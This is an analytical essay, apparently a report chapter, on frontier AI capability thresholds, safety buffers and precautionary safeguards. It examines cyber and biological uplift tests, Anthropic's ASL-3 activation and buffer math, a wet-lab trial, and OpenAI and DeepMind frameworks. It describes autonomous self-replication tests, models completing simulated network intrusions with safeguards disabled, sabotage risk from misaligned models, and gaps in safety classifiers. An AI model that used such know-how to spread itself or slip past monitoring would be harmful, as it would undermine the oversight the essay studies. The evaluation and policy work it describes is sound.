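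The multipliers are guesses made in the paper, though, and the paper presents the 1.5 percent as a target for auditors to check. It is an open question whether any company's vetting meets that target.

### A line where harm does not jump

Anterola and colleagues propose a cyber threshold that is simpler than their harm model. It uses The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Developers would have to strengthen their safeguards once a model could complete the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, using at most 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). Models do better with more tokens, so a model that fails within this limit might succeed beyond it.

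The authors' estimate of added harm under public access rises steadily across this line, by 3 billion dollars a year for each additional completion in ten attempts. The estimate is 49.9 billion dollars a year with no completions, 55.9 billion with two, and 67.9 billion with six, the number Mythos Preview achieved.

The line also doesn't mark the point at which harm becomes unacceptable. The authors use a reference level of 1 billion dollars, taken from laws in California and New York, but their estimate of added harm is already about fifty times that before a model completes the attack even once. Almost all of that harm comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware. In all three calculations, the authors keep the harm from these crimes at the level they assume for Mythos Preview, although a much weaker model would presumably help such criminals less. Their figures therefore can't show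 the capability level at which added harm passes 1 billion dollars.

The authors write that the threshold would stand even if the dollar figures changed. They chose it because no model before 2026 had completed the attack, and because "any completions at all" is harder to dispute than a figure such as 5 percent. These are good reasons for a declared threshold. But even a project designed to base thresholds on expected harm chose its cyber threshold mainly because it was clear and easy to check.

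The dollar figures are also very uncertain. The estimate of global cybercrime could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and every other figure scales with it. Two ways of estimating how often an AI-assisted attack on a company network succeeds gave 60 percent and 8.4 percent, a sevenfold difference that the analysis does not resolve. The figures also leave out the help that AI gives defenders. If that help prevented three quarters of the added harm from the most common crimes, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion.

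The paper's reference level, California's billion-dollar figure, is also an awkward fit because it refers to damage from a single incident, whereas the paper's estimate is a total for a year of mostly small crimes.

Most of these uncertainties don't change the conclusion about public access. Even with the lowest estimate of global cybercrime, public access to a model like Mythos Preview adds 13.6 billion dollars of harm a year, well above the reference level. The conclusion about vetted users is much less certain because it depends on the guessed multipliers.

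The threshold is also less robust to chance than the authors intended. They require the lower end of a standard confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky attempt. But a single success always satisfies that condition. A model with a true success rate of 5 percent has a 40 percent chance of crossing the threshold in ten attempts and a 64 percent chance in twenty. The number of attempts is therefore effectively part of the threshold, and the authors say that testers must fix it in advance.

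Models have already gone well past this threshold. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that its developer planned to release with open weights, completed the attack once in ten attempts, which would be enough to trigger the threshold. The result comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report from the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. Four closed models had already completed the attack. The testers caution that the simulated network has no active defenders, does not penalize setting off alarms, and includes a deliberately planted way in.

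In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reported results from a harder simulation with stronger security and no planted route. Both models succeeded in every completed run with their cyber safeguards disabled. A threshold based on The Last Ones would put these models in the same group as Kimi K3, which is the practical problem with having too few tiers. Anterola and colleagues anticipated this and proposed higher thresholds for finding vulnerabilities independently and for breaking into well-defended targets.

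### Where the method runs out of data

Anterola and colleagues divide a biological weapons attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and multiply the probabilities of success at each stage. If one stage has only a 1 percent chance of success, the whole attack has at most a 1 percent chance, however much a model helps with the others. Models have so far helped most with information and planning, while the main obstacles are physical materials and practical laboratory skill. Anterola and colleagues do not propose a threshold that companies could use today.

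But an attacker may have several ways through a stage, and three independent routes with a 10 percent chance each would together give a 27 percent chance of getting through. Automated laboratories and AI tools for biological design may also weaken the physical obstacles. If better tools raised the chance of success at the hardest stage from 1 percent to 10 percent, the overall probability would rise tenfold. Harm could therefore stay low through years of improvement in the easier stages and then climb quickly, even without a sudden jump in capability.

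The paper could not put numbers on this because sophisticated biological attacks are so rare. Researchers can check their estimates for cybercrime against records of past incidents, but for biological attacks they have to ask experts how hypothetical attackers would fare. The paper also found no test that covers the whole process, still has room for models to improve, and has been validated by several organisations.

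The closest candidate is Anthropic's set of trials with experts, which compare how well people do with and without a model's help. Claude Opus 4 improved scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the published results had no confidence intervals, so the apparent trend may be noise.

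The paper instead describes what a future threshold might require. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at the hardest stages, and a simulation would combine their estimates and the uncertainty in them. The threshold would apply if the simulation showed an attacker's chance of success rising by more than a preset amount, perhaps doubling.

For automated AI research, they drop expected harm because nobody has the experience to estimate it. Their threshold is AI progress at five times the usual rate for at least three months, measured by a company's scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. This reconciles OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, which look different. OpenAI's threshold involves progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months, while Anthropic's involves double the usual rate for a year. If "several months" means three, both amount to an extra year of progress.

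Mythos Preview did not reach the proposed threshold. Anthropic's scores rose 16 points in the 134 days between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, about 2.7 times the earlier rate, which amounts to roughly seven months of extra progress. The method measures only past progress, so it can't show how much a new model will speed up work on its successors.

### What the invented example leaves out

Both versions of the example assume that the same party bears the harm and the cost of safeguards, but a developer pays for its safeguards while other people suffer most of the harm. A developer that bore only a tenth of the harm would wait until total harm reached 500 million dollars a year before buying the package, which would be more than three units of capability too late. A well-placed threshold would correct for this, but the developer would have an incentive to argue for a higher one.

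Measuring risk by expected harm also makes a small chance of a disaster equivalent to a steady stream of minor losses with the same average. Many regulators distinguish the two by setting separate limits for accidents that kill several people at once. A society that especially wants to avoid catastrophes would set the threshold lower than in the example.

The harm curve may move as well. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind expects capability thresholds to change as society adapts to AI. If better defences halved the harm from every model, the threshold in the example would rise by one unit. Safeguards can also hinder those defences. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks might slow or stop legitimate security work. The drawbacks counted against a package of safeguards should include the protection that defenders lose.

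The example also assumes that the developer knows exactly how capable its model is and can install the safeguards as soon as they become worthwhile. In practice, tests are less precise and safeguards take time to build, so a developer that waits until its model reaches the threshold will often install them too late.

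## Safety buffers below a threshold

A safety buffer is the gap between the capability level that triggers stronger safeguards and the higher level that the developer fears. Danger doesn't have to change at all at the trigger, which only marks the point where the developer should act. The buffer therefore answers the simplest version of the objection that capability thresholds assume danger comes in steps.

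Anthropic built its 2023 policy around safety buffers. The company trains models in discrete sizes and serious tests take a long time, so it could easily train a model past a threshold before finding out. It therefore designed its tests to trigger slightly below the capability levels that concerned it. If this worked, a model would trigger the test for the next level before reaching the dangerous level itself, and Anthropic would stop training until the safeguards were ready.

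A buffer can work whether or not harm jumps. If harm jumps at the level of concern, the buffer keeps models without safeguards below that level. If harm rises smoothly, safeguards arrive somewhat early, which in the invented example was better than arriving equally late. In both cases, capability has to rise gradually enough for a test to be run while the model is still inside the buffer.

### How big a buffer has to be

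Anthropic measured its buffer in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. A fourfold increase in effective compute improves a model as much as training the previous one with four times the computing power would. The company aimed for a sixfold buffer, so its tests should trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the dangerous capability would appear.

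The buffer has to cover growth between tests, growth while the developer finishes testing and builds safeguards, and any error in the tests. Growth compounds, so these multiply:

B = G₁ × G₂ × E

Here B is the buffer, G₁ is the growth in effective compute between tests, G₂ is the growth during testing and building, and E is the factor by which the tests may underestimate the model's capabilities.

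Anthropic's 2023 policy required a test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the trigger at one test and has four times the effective compute at the next. Only another 1.5-fold increase would then take it to the dangerous level. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the testing interval so that it could keep training while it ran the tests.

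If effective compute grows g times a year, the number of months that a buffer lasts is

t = 12 × ln B / ln g

A sixfold buffer lasts about 9.8 months at ninefold yearly growth, the rate Anthropic's current policy uses as an illustration. If the pace doubled, growth would be 81-fold a year and the buffer would last about 4.9 months.

The parts of a buffer add up quickly. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month. Suppose, using invented figures, that the safeguards then take another six months and that the tests underestimate the model's capabilities by a factor of two.

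| What the buffer must cover | Growth of 9x a year | Growth of 81x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth until the next test | 4x | 4x |
| One month of testing | 1.2x | 1.4x |
| Six months of building safeguards | 3x | 9x |
| Test error | 2x | 2x |
| **Buffer needed if training continues** | **29x** | **104x** |
| **Buffer needed if training pauses** | **9.6x** | **11.5x** |

A sixfold buffer would be just enough, even at the faster rate, if the tests were perfect and the developer paused, but it would be too small if the tests were off by a factor of two.

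The size of the buffer depends most on whether the developer pauses. A developer that stops training when a test triggers needs no margin for building safeguards, which in this example shrinks the buffer by a factor of three or nine. Anthropic's 2023 policy promised such a pause. Its current policy promises a delay only in certain situations, such as when the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable models. Without a firm promise to pause, a fixed buffer would have to be much larger than under the 2023 policy.

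Some safeguards also take far longer than six months. In 2023 Anthropic guessed that security for its fourth safety level would need new research and "multiple years of advance planning." At ninefold growth a year, a two-year buffer would have to cover 81-fold growth, plus a margin for testing intervals and errors. It is hard to see how any test could give that much warning, so developers have to start on such safeguards well before a trigger is reached.

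Steady growth is a simplification, because effective compute rises in bursts when a company trains a new model. If a training run lasts three months and uses computing power at a constant rate, the model's total compute grows sixfold in the last two and a half months. Tests triggered by compute suit these bursts better than tests scheduled by date. Anthropic used both, adding a test every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools.

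### Errors in the tests

The test error is the hardest part of the buffer to estimate. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may appear to lack an ability that someone who stole it could easily uncover. A model tested halfway through training has not yet had all its fine-tuning. People may also find better ways to use a model after its release. The May 2025 policy left room for this, but Anthropic admitted that such effects were very difficult to estimate.

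One remedy is to make the test easier than the real task. In 2023, Anthropic planned to look for early signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own, using tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. One task was to write a simple program that spreads itself across almost undefended machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, since Anthropic expected a developer could easily improve on a 10 percent success rate. Passing half the tasks would trigger the threshold, a low mark that Anthropic chose to create the buffer.

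Even so, the test could miss a model by chance. The policy listed five sample tasks, so a model needed to pass three. Suppose a model has an independent 10 percent chance of success on each attempt. It would pass any one task 65 percent of the time and at least three of the five about 77 percent of the time, so the test would miss it nearly a quarter of the time. With 20 such tasks, the miss rate would fall to about 5 percent. Anthropic called the five tasks placeholders and expected to change them.

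### What happened to the sixfold buffer

Anthropic used the sixfold figure for about a year. In October 2024, it reviewed its own compliance and found that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. It could not confidently predict how far a model was from a threshold with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It had also finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.

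Anthropic then replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how further training and research would affect a model's capabilities and test results. According to the changelog in its current policy, a precise buffer is an aspiration, but the science of evaluation is not yet mature enough to support one. The company also extended the three-month interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had pushed teams to prioritize frequent testing over good testing. It kept the requirement to test after a fourfold increase in effective compute.

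The longer interval could be worthwhile if it made the tests accurate enough. Suppose improvements made after training triple effective compute each year. An extra three months then multiplies the buffer by about 1.3, and better tests would have to reduce the error by about a quarter to compensate. Anthropic could not do this calculation with real figures. It explained in its 2025 policy that it counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no good way to measure them.

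The 2025 policy allowed some adjustment near a threshold. If a model was just below one, the officer in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place. If the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would apply the stronger safeguards anyway.

Anthropic's current policy has no numerical buffer or fixed testing interval. It requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses when the company releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. The threshold for automated research has some margin built in, because it can be met when Anthropic expects progress to double, even if no doubling has happened yet.

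### If capability jumps

Anthropic thought the 2024 lapse posed minimal risk because at the time, it wrote, "capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale." It added that it might need quantitative predictions in the future.

Anthropic defended its loose buffer by appealing to smooth progress, which is almost the opposite of the view that critics attribute to developers in the staircase objection. The defence has some merit, since gradual progress in earlier models makes a surprise in the next one less likely. But a buffer matters most when progress stops being gradual, and Anthropic did not say how large a surprise its rough predictions allowed for.

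Fast progress is easier to handle than a jump. Anterola and colleagues estimated that progress between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview was about 2.7 times the earlier rate. If growth in effective compute had sped up by the same factor from a baseline of ninefold a year, a sixfold buffer would have lasted only 3.6 months. A developer that tested after every fourfold increase would still have caught the model inside the buffer, but would have had to test about every 2.8 months.

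If a capability jumps suddenly, a model can be safely below the trigger at one test and past the dangerous level at the next. This can happen even when the underlying skills improve gradually. Suppose an attack has ten steps and a model must complete all of them. If it completes each step 70 percent of the time, it completes the whole attack about 3 percent of the time. That rises to 11 percent at 80 percent per step, and to 35 percent at 90 percent per step. A test of the whole attack would show a very low success rate for a long time and then a rapid rise. Testing each step separately would give much earlier warning.

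Anthropic's 2023 policy included plans in case the buffer failed. If a model passed the next safety level during training, the company would lock down access to its weights, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them. If a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check how existing customers were using it. It expected the buffer would usually make a full withdrawal unnecessary.

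### Other ways to get early warning

Of the options, easier proxy tests take the least work. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic reasoned that a model unable to do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours could not automate AI research either, so failing at those tasks was enough to rule out both of its research thresholds. A proxy like this works well until models start to pass it. The developer then has to test for the real threshold. A comparison of companies' plans, *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025), lists automated proxy tests alongside slower checks such as red-teaming and expert consultation.

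Google DeepMind relies on what it calls early warning evaluations. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an "alert threshold" below each Critical Capability Level. The alert should go off if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The company may test more often or move the threshold if progress becomes too fast for the existing buffer. This is a sensible response to the problem of 81-fold growth, but the framework gives no figure for the buffer and leaves the adjustment to the company's judgment.

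Google can also raise an alert threshold if a model reaches it but still seems far from the critical level. Anthropic's 2023 policy similarly let the company replace a test that proved too cautious, as long as it updated the policy before resuming training. Developers need some way to correct bad tests, but a buffer offers little protection if they tend to discover that a test was too cautious only when it delays their work.

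Google's treatment of research automation shows that test error can vary by risk. Terrorists or foreign governments might work harder than Google to draw dangerous help out of a model, so Google's tests for misuse have to allow for that. Google does not expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it can judge how well its models automate research partly from how much they speed up its own work.

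The same framework adds "Tracked Capability Levels" below some of the critical ones. Unlike a buffer, they address a smaller but real danger, which Google calls "significant" risk, while the critical levels address "severe" risk. Critics of large tiers should prefer these smaller steps. A model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case, a structured argument that it is safe enough to deploy. At a tracked level, the company still assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, but the framework does not require a safety case.

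The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires a safety margin. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, companies must quantify it in the full risk assessment before release, accounting for past gaps in their evaluations and risks to their safeguards. Anthropic's sixfold buffer was a distance from a dangerous capability and did not account for the possibility that safeguards might fail. METR's (2025) template, which is based mainly on the code, asks for "appropriate safety margins" without specifying their size.

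In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the code also requires companies to run lighter tests at set points, which they can define by measures such as time, training compute, stage of development or the number of people with access. Where companies have set risk tiers, they must also estimate when they will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier they have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and companies must explain the assumptions behind it. A developer could use the estimate to check whether it has enough time to build the next set of safeguards.

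*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) goes further by proposing to replace today's capability levels with a standard list of "precursory capabilities," the smaller skills that a model must have before it can do something dangerous. Companies would choose which of them trigger safeguards. The list would make policies easier to compare, and outsiders could check more easily whether a model had reached a trigger.

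A buffer based on precursor skills, unlike one measured in compute, doesn't require the developer to know how capability grows with scale. If a skill really is necessary for the danger, a model without it cannot pose that danger, however quickly its other skills improve. But a model might gain several missing skills in the same training run, leaving the developer no time to respond. The developer might also overlook a route to the danger that doesn't need the skill.

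The main objection Pistillo considers is that nobody understands AI capabilities well enough to write the list, and that it would soon go out of date. The International Organization for Standardization usually takes about three years to produce a standard. At ninefold growth a year, effective compute would rise 729-fold in that time. Pistillo proposes starting with the parts that experts already agree on and working through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, before a formal standards organisation takes over. That would be quicker, but the first version would come from the companies it is supposed to constrain.

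### Does a buffer only move the line?

A sceptic could object that a buffer replaces one arbitrary line with another. If a threshold of a 10 percent chance of success for a novice weapon-maker was arbitrary, a trigger somewhat below 10 percent is no less so. This is right in a narrow sense, because a threshold with a sixfold buffer requires the same action at the same time as an unbuffered threshold set at a sixth of the effective compute.

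Stating the danger threshold and the start of the buffer separately lets outsiders check the judgment behind each. The threshold reflects a judgment about danger, while the size of the buffer below it depends on how often the developer tests, how long safeguards take to build, and how large the testing errors may be. A developer can therefore shrink the buffer when its tests improve, or enlarge it when progress speeds up, without changing its view of what is dangerous. If the threshold is partly arbitrary, so is the buffer's position, though its size can still be justified.

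Readers of Anthropic's 2023 policy argued over a more practical version of this problem. Some model will be the first to need stronger safeguards, however large the buffer, and one critic thought it safer for a company to have those safeguards before training that model. The critic asked whether researchers should go ahead if they see a 10 percent chance that the next fourfold increase will trigger the tests. A defender of the policy replied that more sensitive tests could make a missed warning very unlikely, so this was an engineering problem rather than a flaw in the basic idea.

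The defender has the better argument if the buffer is sound. A 10 percent chance of triggering a test is much less alarming than a 10 percent chance of reaching the dangerous level, because a model should trigger the test before it reaches that level. If the buffer is mostly guesswork, as Anthropic's partly was by 2024, the two chances may be similar, and the critic's caution makes more sense.

### Can anyone size a buffer without a risk model?

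A company needs less information about the outside world to set a buffer than to set the threshold above it. The size of the buffer depends on how fast capabilities grow, how often the company tests its models and how long safeguards take to build. The company can estimate these without knowing how many terrorists might use its model or how many people they might kill. This partly answers the objection that nobody can choose a buffer's size without knowing how risk rises with capability, which developers can't yet estimate well.

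Potential harm matters when a company decides how sure it wants to be that its buffer is large enough. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that its tests underrate a model by more than a factor of two, and a 1 percent chance that they underrate it by more than a factor of five. Guarding against the larger error would take a buffer 2.5 times as large. That may well be worthwhile for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but not for one that would slightly increase email fraud.

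A company that sets its safety buffer in units of risk needs a full risk model. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank IAPS, tentatively suggests setting the threshold for Anthropic's third safety level, or another company's equivalent, at a hundredth of the risk that triggers the fourth. If the fourth level began at a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk before safeguards, the third would begin at 1 in a million. The warning time depends on how fast risk grows with effective compute. With effective compute growing ninefold a year, moving from the third threshold to the fourth takes about 25 months if risk is proportional to effective compute, but less than 13 if risk rises with its square.

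## Raising safeguards before a threshold is shown to be crossed

Because tests are imprecise, a developer sometimes can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under precautionary activation, the developer applies the next tier's safeguards because it can't rule out that the model needs them. It accepts that the safeguards may be unnecessary in order to avoid waiting when the model has already crossed.

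Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, W the cost of wrongly waiting and A the cost of wrongly acting. Waiting has an expected cost of pW and acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)A, so acting is better when

p > A / (A + W)

If wrongly waiting is ten times as bad as wrongly acting, the developer should act once p exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. If it is a hundred times as bad, the cutoff is about 1 percent, and if the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50 percent.

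Suppose raising safeguards unnecessarily costs $1 million and wrongly waiting costs $10 million. If the developer thinks there is an 8 percent chance that the threshold has been crossed, waiting has an expected cost of $800,000 and raising safeguards has one of $920,000. At 10 percent, the expected costs are $1 million for waiting and $900,000 for raising safeguards. An increase of two percentage points therefore switches the developer's best choice from the old safeguards to the new ones.

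This rule still treats a model as either across the line or not, but the case for acting early also holds when harm rises smoothly with capability. In the earlier invented example, harm was 2ᶜ million dollars a year, and a 40-million-dollar package that prevented 80 percent of it was worth buying once c passed about 5.6. Suppose tests leave the developer unsure whether c is 3 or 7, with equal chances. Its average estimate is 5, which is below the threshold. But harm is then either 8 million or 128 million dollars, for an average of 68 million, and the package would prevent about 54 million of that on average. The package is therefore worth buying, although it would not be if the developer knew that c was 5. When harm rises faster and faster with capability, uncertainty about capability raises the expected harm, which is a reason to act early.

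### Anthropic's activation of ASL-3

In the best-documented case, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model needed them, but it applied them because it had not yet shown that the model was far enough below a threshold. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started preparing before any model required ASL-3 because it expected that one might soon.

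The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model divides the company's tests into "rule-out" tests, which can show that a model is below a threshold, and "rule-in" tests, which can show that it has crossed one. Most were rule-out tests. Rule-in tests are much harder to run because they usually involve trials with people.

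| Test | Limits set by Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a biological attack, with and without the model | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the unaided score; significant extra risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
| First long virology task | Ruled out below 50%; ruled in above 80% | 83% |
| Second long virology task | Ruled out below 50%; ruled in above 80% | 72% |
| Questions on biological weapons | Concern if the model matches or beats experts on more than 80% | 17 of 33 (52%) |

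These results are mixed. The model passed the rule-in mark on one virology task but not on the other. It did slightly worse than its predecessor on the weapons questions, though Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. Biosecurity specialists who questioned the model found substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

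In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, give or take 13 points, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent, with the same margin. The ratio of the two scores, 2.53, was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. At the extremes of both margins, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, a range that includes both of Anthropic's limits. Every participant made at least one critical mistake, and writing a plan is a weak proxy for making a weapon.

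Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day under the weaker ASL-2 safeguards. It scored 55 and 63.5 percent on the two virology tasks, which also put it in the range that called for more evaluation. Anthropic decided that it was still far enough below the threshold, partly because it improved people's plans by a factor of only 1.7. The decision may well have been right, but it shows that precaution still requires a line. Even without having to judge whether a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic had to judge how close a model could come to it before needing stronger safeguards.

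The new safeguards for Opus 4 were fairly narrow. Classifiers, which are separate AI models that monitor requests and answers, blocked extended help with weapons but did not try to block every commonly available fact. More than 100 security controls, including limits on how quickly data could leave the company's systems, protected the model's weights. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. Being able to reverse the decision reduces the harm of adding safeguards unnecessarily, so adding them makes sense even at a lower probability that the model has crossed the threshold.

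The safeguards also turned out to be less complete than the announcement implied. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations with its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). When the company disclosed the gap in August 2026, it raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons. The safeguards had been weaker than the company thought, though the model's abilities hadn't changed.

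### A trial in a real laboratory

Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, hoping that better evidence would settle whether its models had crossed the threshold. It has not named the trial. The closest published match is by the research group Active Site, which thanks Anthropic employees for help with the trial's design and operations. Anthropic's trial may be a different one, since Karnofsky still described its results as forthcoming six days after Active Site published.

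Active Site ran the largest trial of its kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other half had only the internet. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone in a laboratory on tasks resembling the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless, and the researchers assessing the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

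The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

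The trial had too few successes to give a firm answer. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

An invented starting belief shows how little such a trial can change the decision. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its model has crossed the threshold, and that crossing means doubling a novice's odds. A trial this weak would miss the effect 64 percent of the time, and would correctly find nothing 95 percent of the time if there were no effect. After a null result, the probability that the model has crossed is

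(0.30 × 0.64) / (0.30 × 0.64 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 22 percent

That is still well above 1 in 11 (about 9 percent), so the developer should keep its safeguards. If crossing the threshold meant tripling the odds, the probability would fall to about 11 percent, which is still just above 1 in 11.

The trial may also have underestimated what a determined attacker could do. About 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and no participant had to combine the steps into one continuous project.

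Still, a follow-up survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, found that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together once they had seen the results and one another's forecasts. The forecasters also expected that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double even if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from AI.

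A bigger problem was how long the trial took. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), noted that four new frontier models launched while it was running. The trial cost 1.9 million dollars and took four people more than a year, while companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The researcher suggested running large trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests, and building safeguards before a trial shows they are urgently needed. This approach would not work for open-weight models, because their developers can't tighten the safeguards later.

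### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026 Anthropic described its position on biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity." Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high, and the laboratory results were still ambiguous.

This experience led Karnofsky to call the idea of a single "risk line" a mistake. He had pictured a line that a company would cross early enough to avoid imposing serious risk on the world, but late enough that a campaign for global action would have a realistic chance. Nine months after activating ASL-3, however, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

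The single threshold had become two, a lower one above which a developer can no longer show that its model is safe enough for the old safeguards, and an upper one above which it can show that the model is dangerous. Anthropic's tests had separate lower and upper limits from the start, at 50 and 80 percent for virology tasks and 2.8 and 5 times for planning. But the company had not expected a model, and then its successors, to stay between the two for so long.

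Suppose a government worries most about holding back a valuable industry for nothing, and considers acting wrongly ten times as bad as waiting wrongly. By the same rule, it should act only when the probability exceeds 10 in 11, or about 91 percent. A cautious developer and this government could read the same test results, agree that the probability is 40 percent, and still reasonably make opposite decisions.

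Better tests would shorten the time an estimate spends between 9 and 91 percent, though they would not narrow the gap between those figures. A perfect test would move everyone's estimate straight to 0 or 100 percent. With weak tests and slow trials, the estimate can stay between 9 and 91 percent for several generations of models.

### Ruling out automated research

Anthropic faced the same difficulty in February 2026, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, then defined as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says that its scores had roughly reached the level below which the company could easily rule the threshold out, so the company could no longer rely much on its usual evidence.

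The decision therefore depended mainly on impressions of how the model handled long, complex work and on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, even with the better tools expected soon. Their answers are useful evidence because they used the model in their own work. But even if they had been a random sample of the staff, zero out of 16 would be consistent with about one employee in six believing that the model had crossed the threshold. The respondents also worked for the company whose policy was at stake.

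Anthropic did what the threshold required without deciding that the model had crossed it. If it had decided so, its policy would have required it to identify the most pressing risks from a model with harmful goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic had already promised to write such a report, called a sabotage risk report, for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It published the one for Opus 4.6 on February 10. The threshold also required ASL-3 security, which the model already had, so deciding that the model had crossed it would have changed little in practice.

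The report was more useful to outside reviewers than a yes-or-no answer. METR reviewed it and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible," though it found several of the supporting claims weak. METR's confidence rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident, evidence Anthropic did not have when it had to decide whether to release the model.

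METR was less satisfied with Anthropic's separate argument that the risk from automated research was very low. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026), which covers the February report, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR did not find that the risk was high, so this review too left the level of risk unsettled.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

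Like Anthropic, OpenAI has applied a full set of safeguards as a precaution. In July 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, and turned on the matching safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds allow a smaller first step. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, the company planned more frequent tests and sped up its work on safeguards, without concluding that the model had reached the critical level. This approach takes less work than activating every safeguard. It makes sense when further tests could soon show whether the model has reached the critical level, but it is riskier when, as with the laboratory trial, the results would come only after several more models.

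With an alert, outsiders can also see more clearly what a company has found, because an alert has its own name and a lower standard of evidence. A model gets the same "High" label and the same safeguards whether the company is being cautious or has found that the model crossed the threshold, so people who see only the label may confuse the two.

OpenAI's later finding that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity was not precautionary. Testers can let a model attack a simulated network and see whether it succeeds, but they can't safely let a novice build a biological weapon. The zone of ambiguity is therefore likely to be much narrower for cyberattacks than for biology.

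### Where the thresholds stood in late 2026

Anthropic's current policy has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 covers models that could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel ones.

| Threshold | Anthropic's findings in 2026 |
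|---|---|
| Known weapons (CB-1) | June: treated as reached. September: judged to have been reached. |
| Novel weapons (CB-2) | June: not reached, but a "much less clear" judgment than before. September: not reached, "with some uncertainty." |
| Automated AI research | February: not reached, but hard to rule out. November: reached under the current definition, based on expected progress. |
| Harmful manipulation, second tier | September: inconclusive. |

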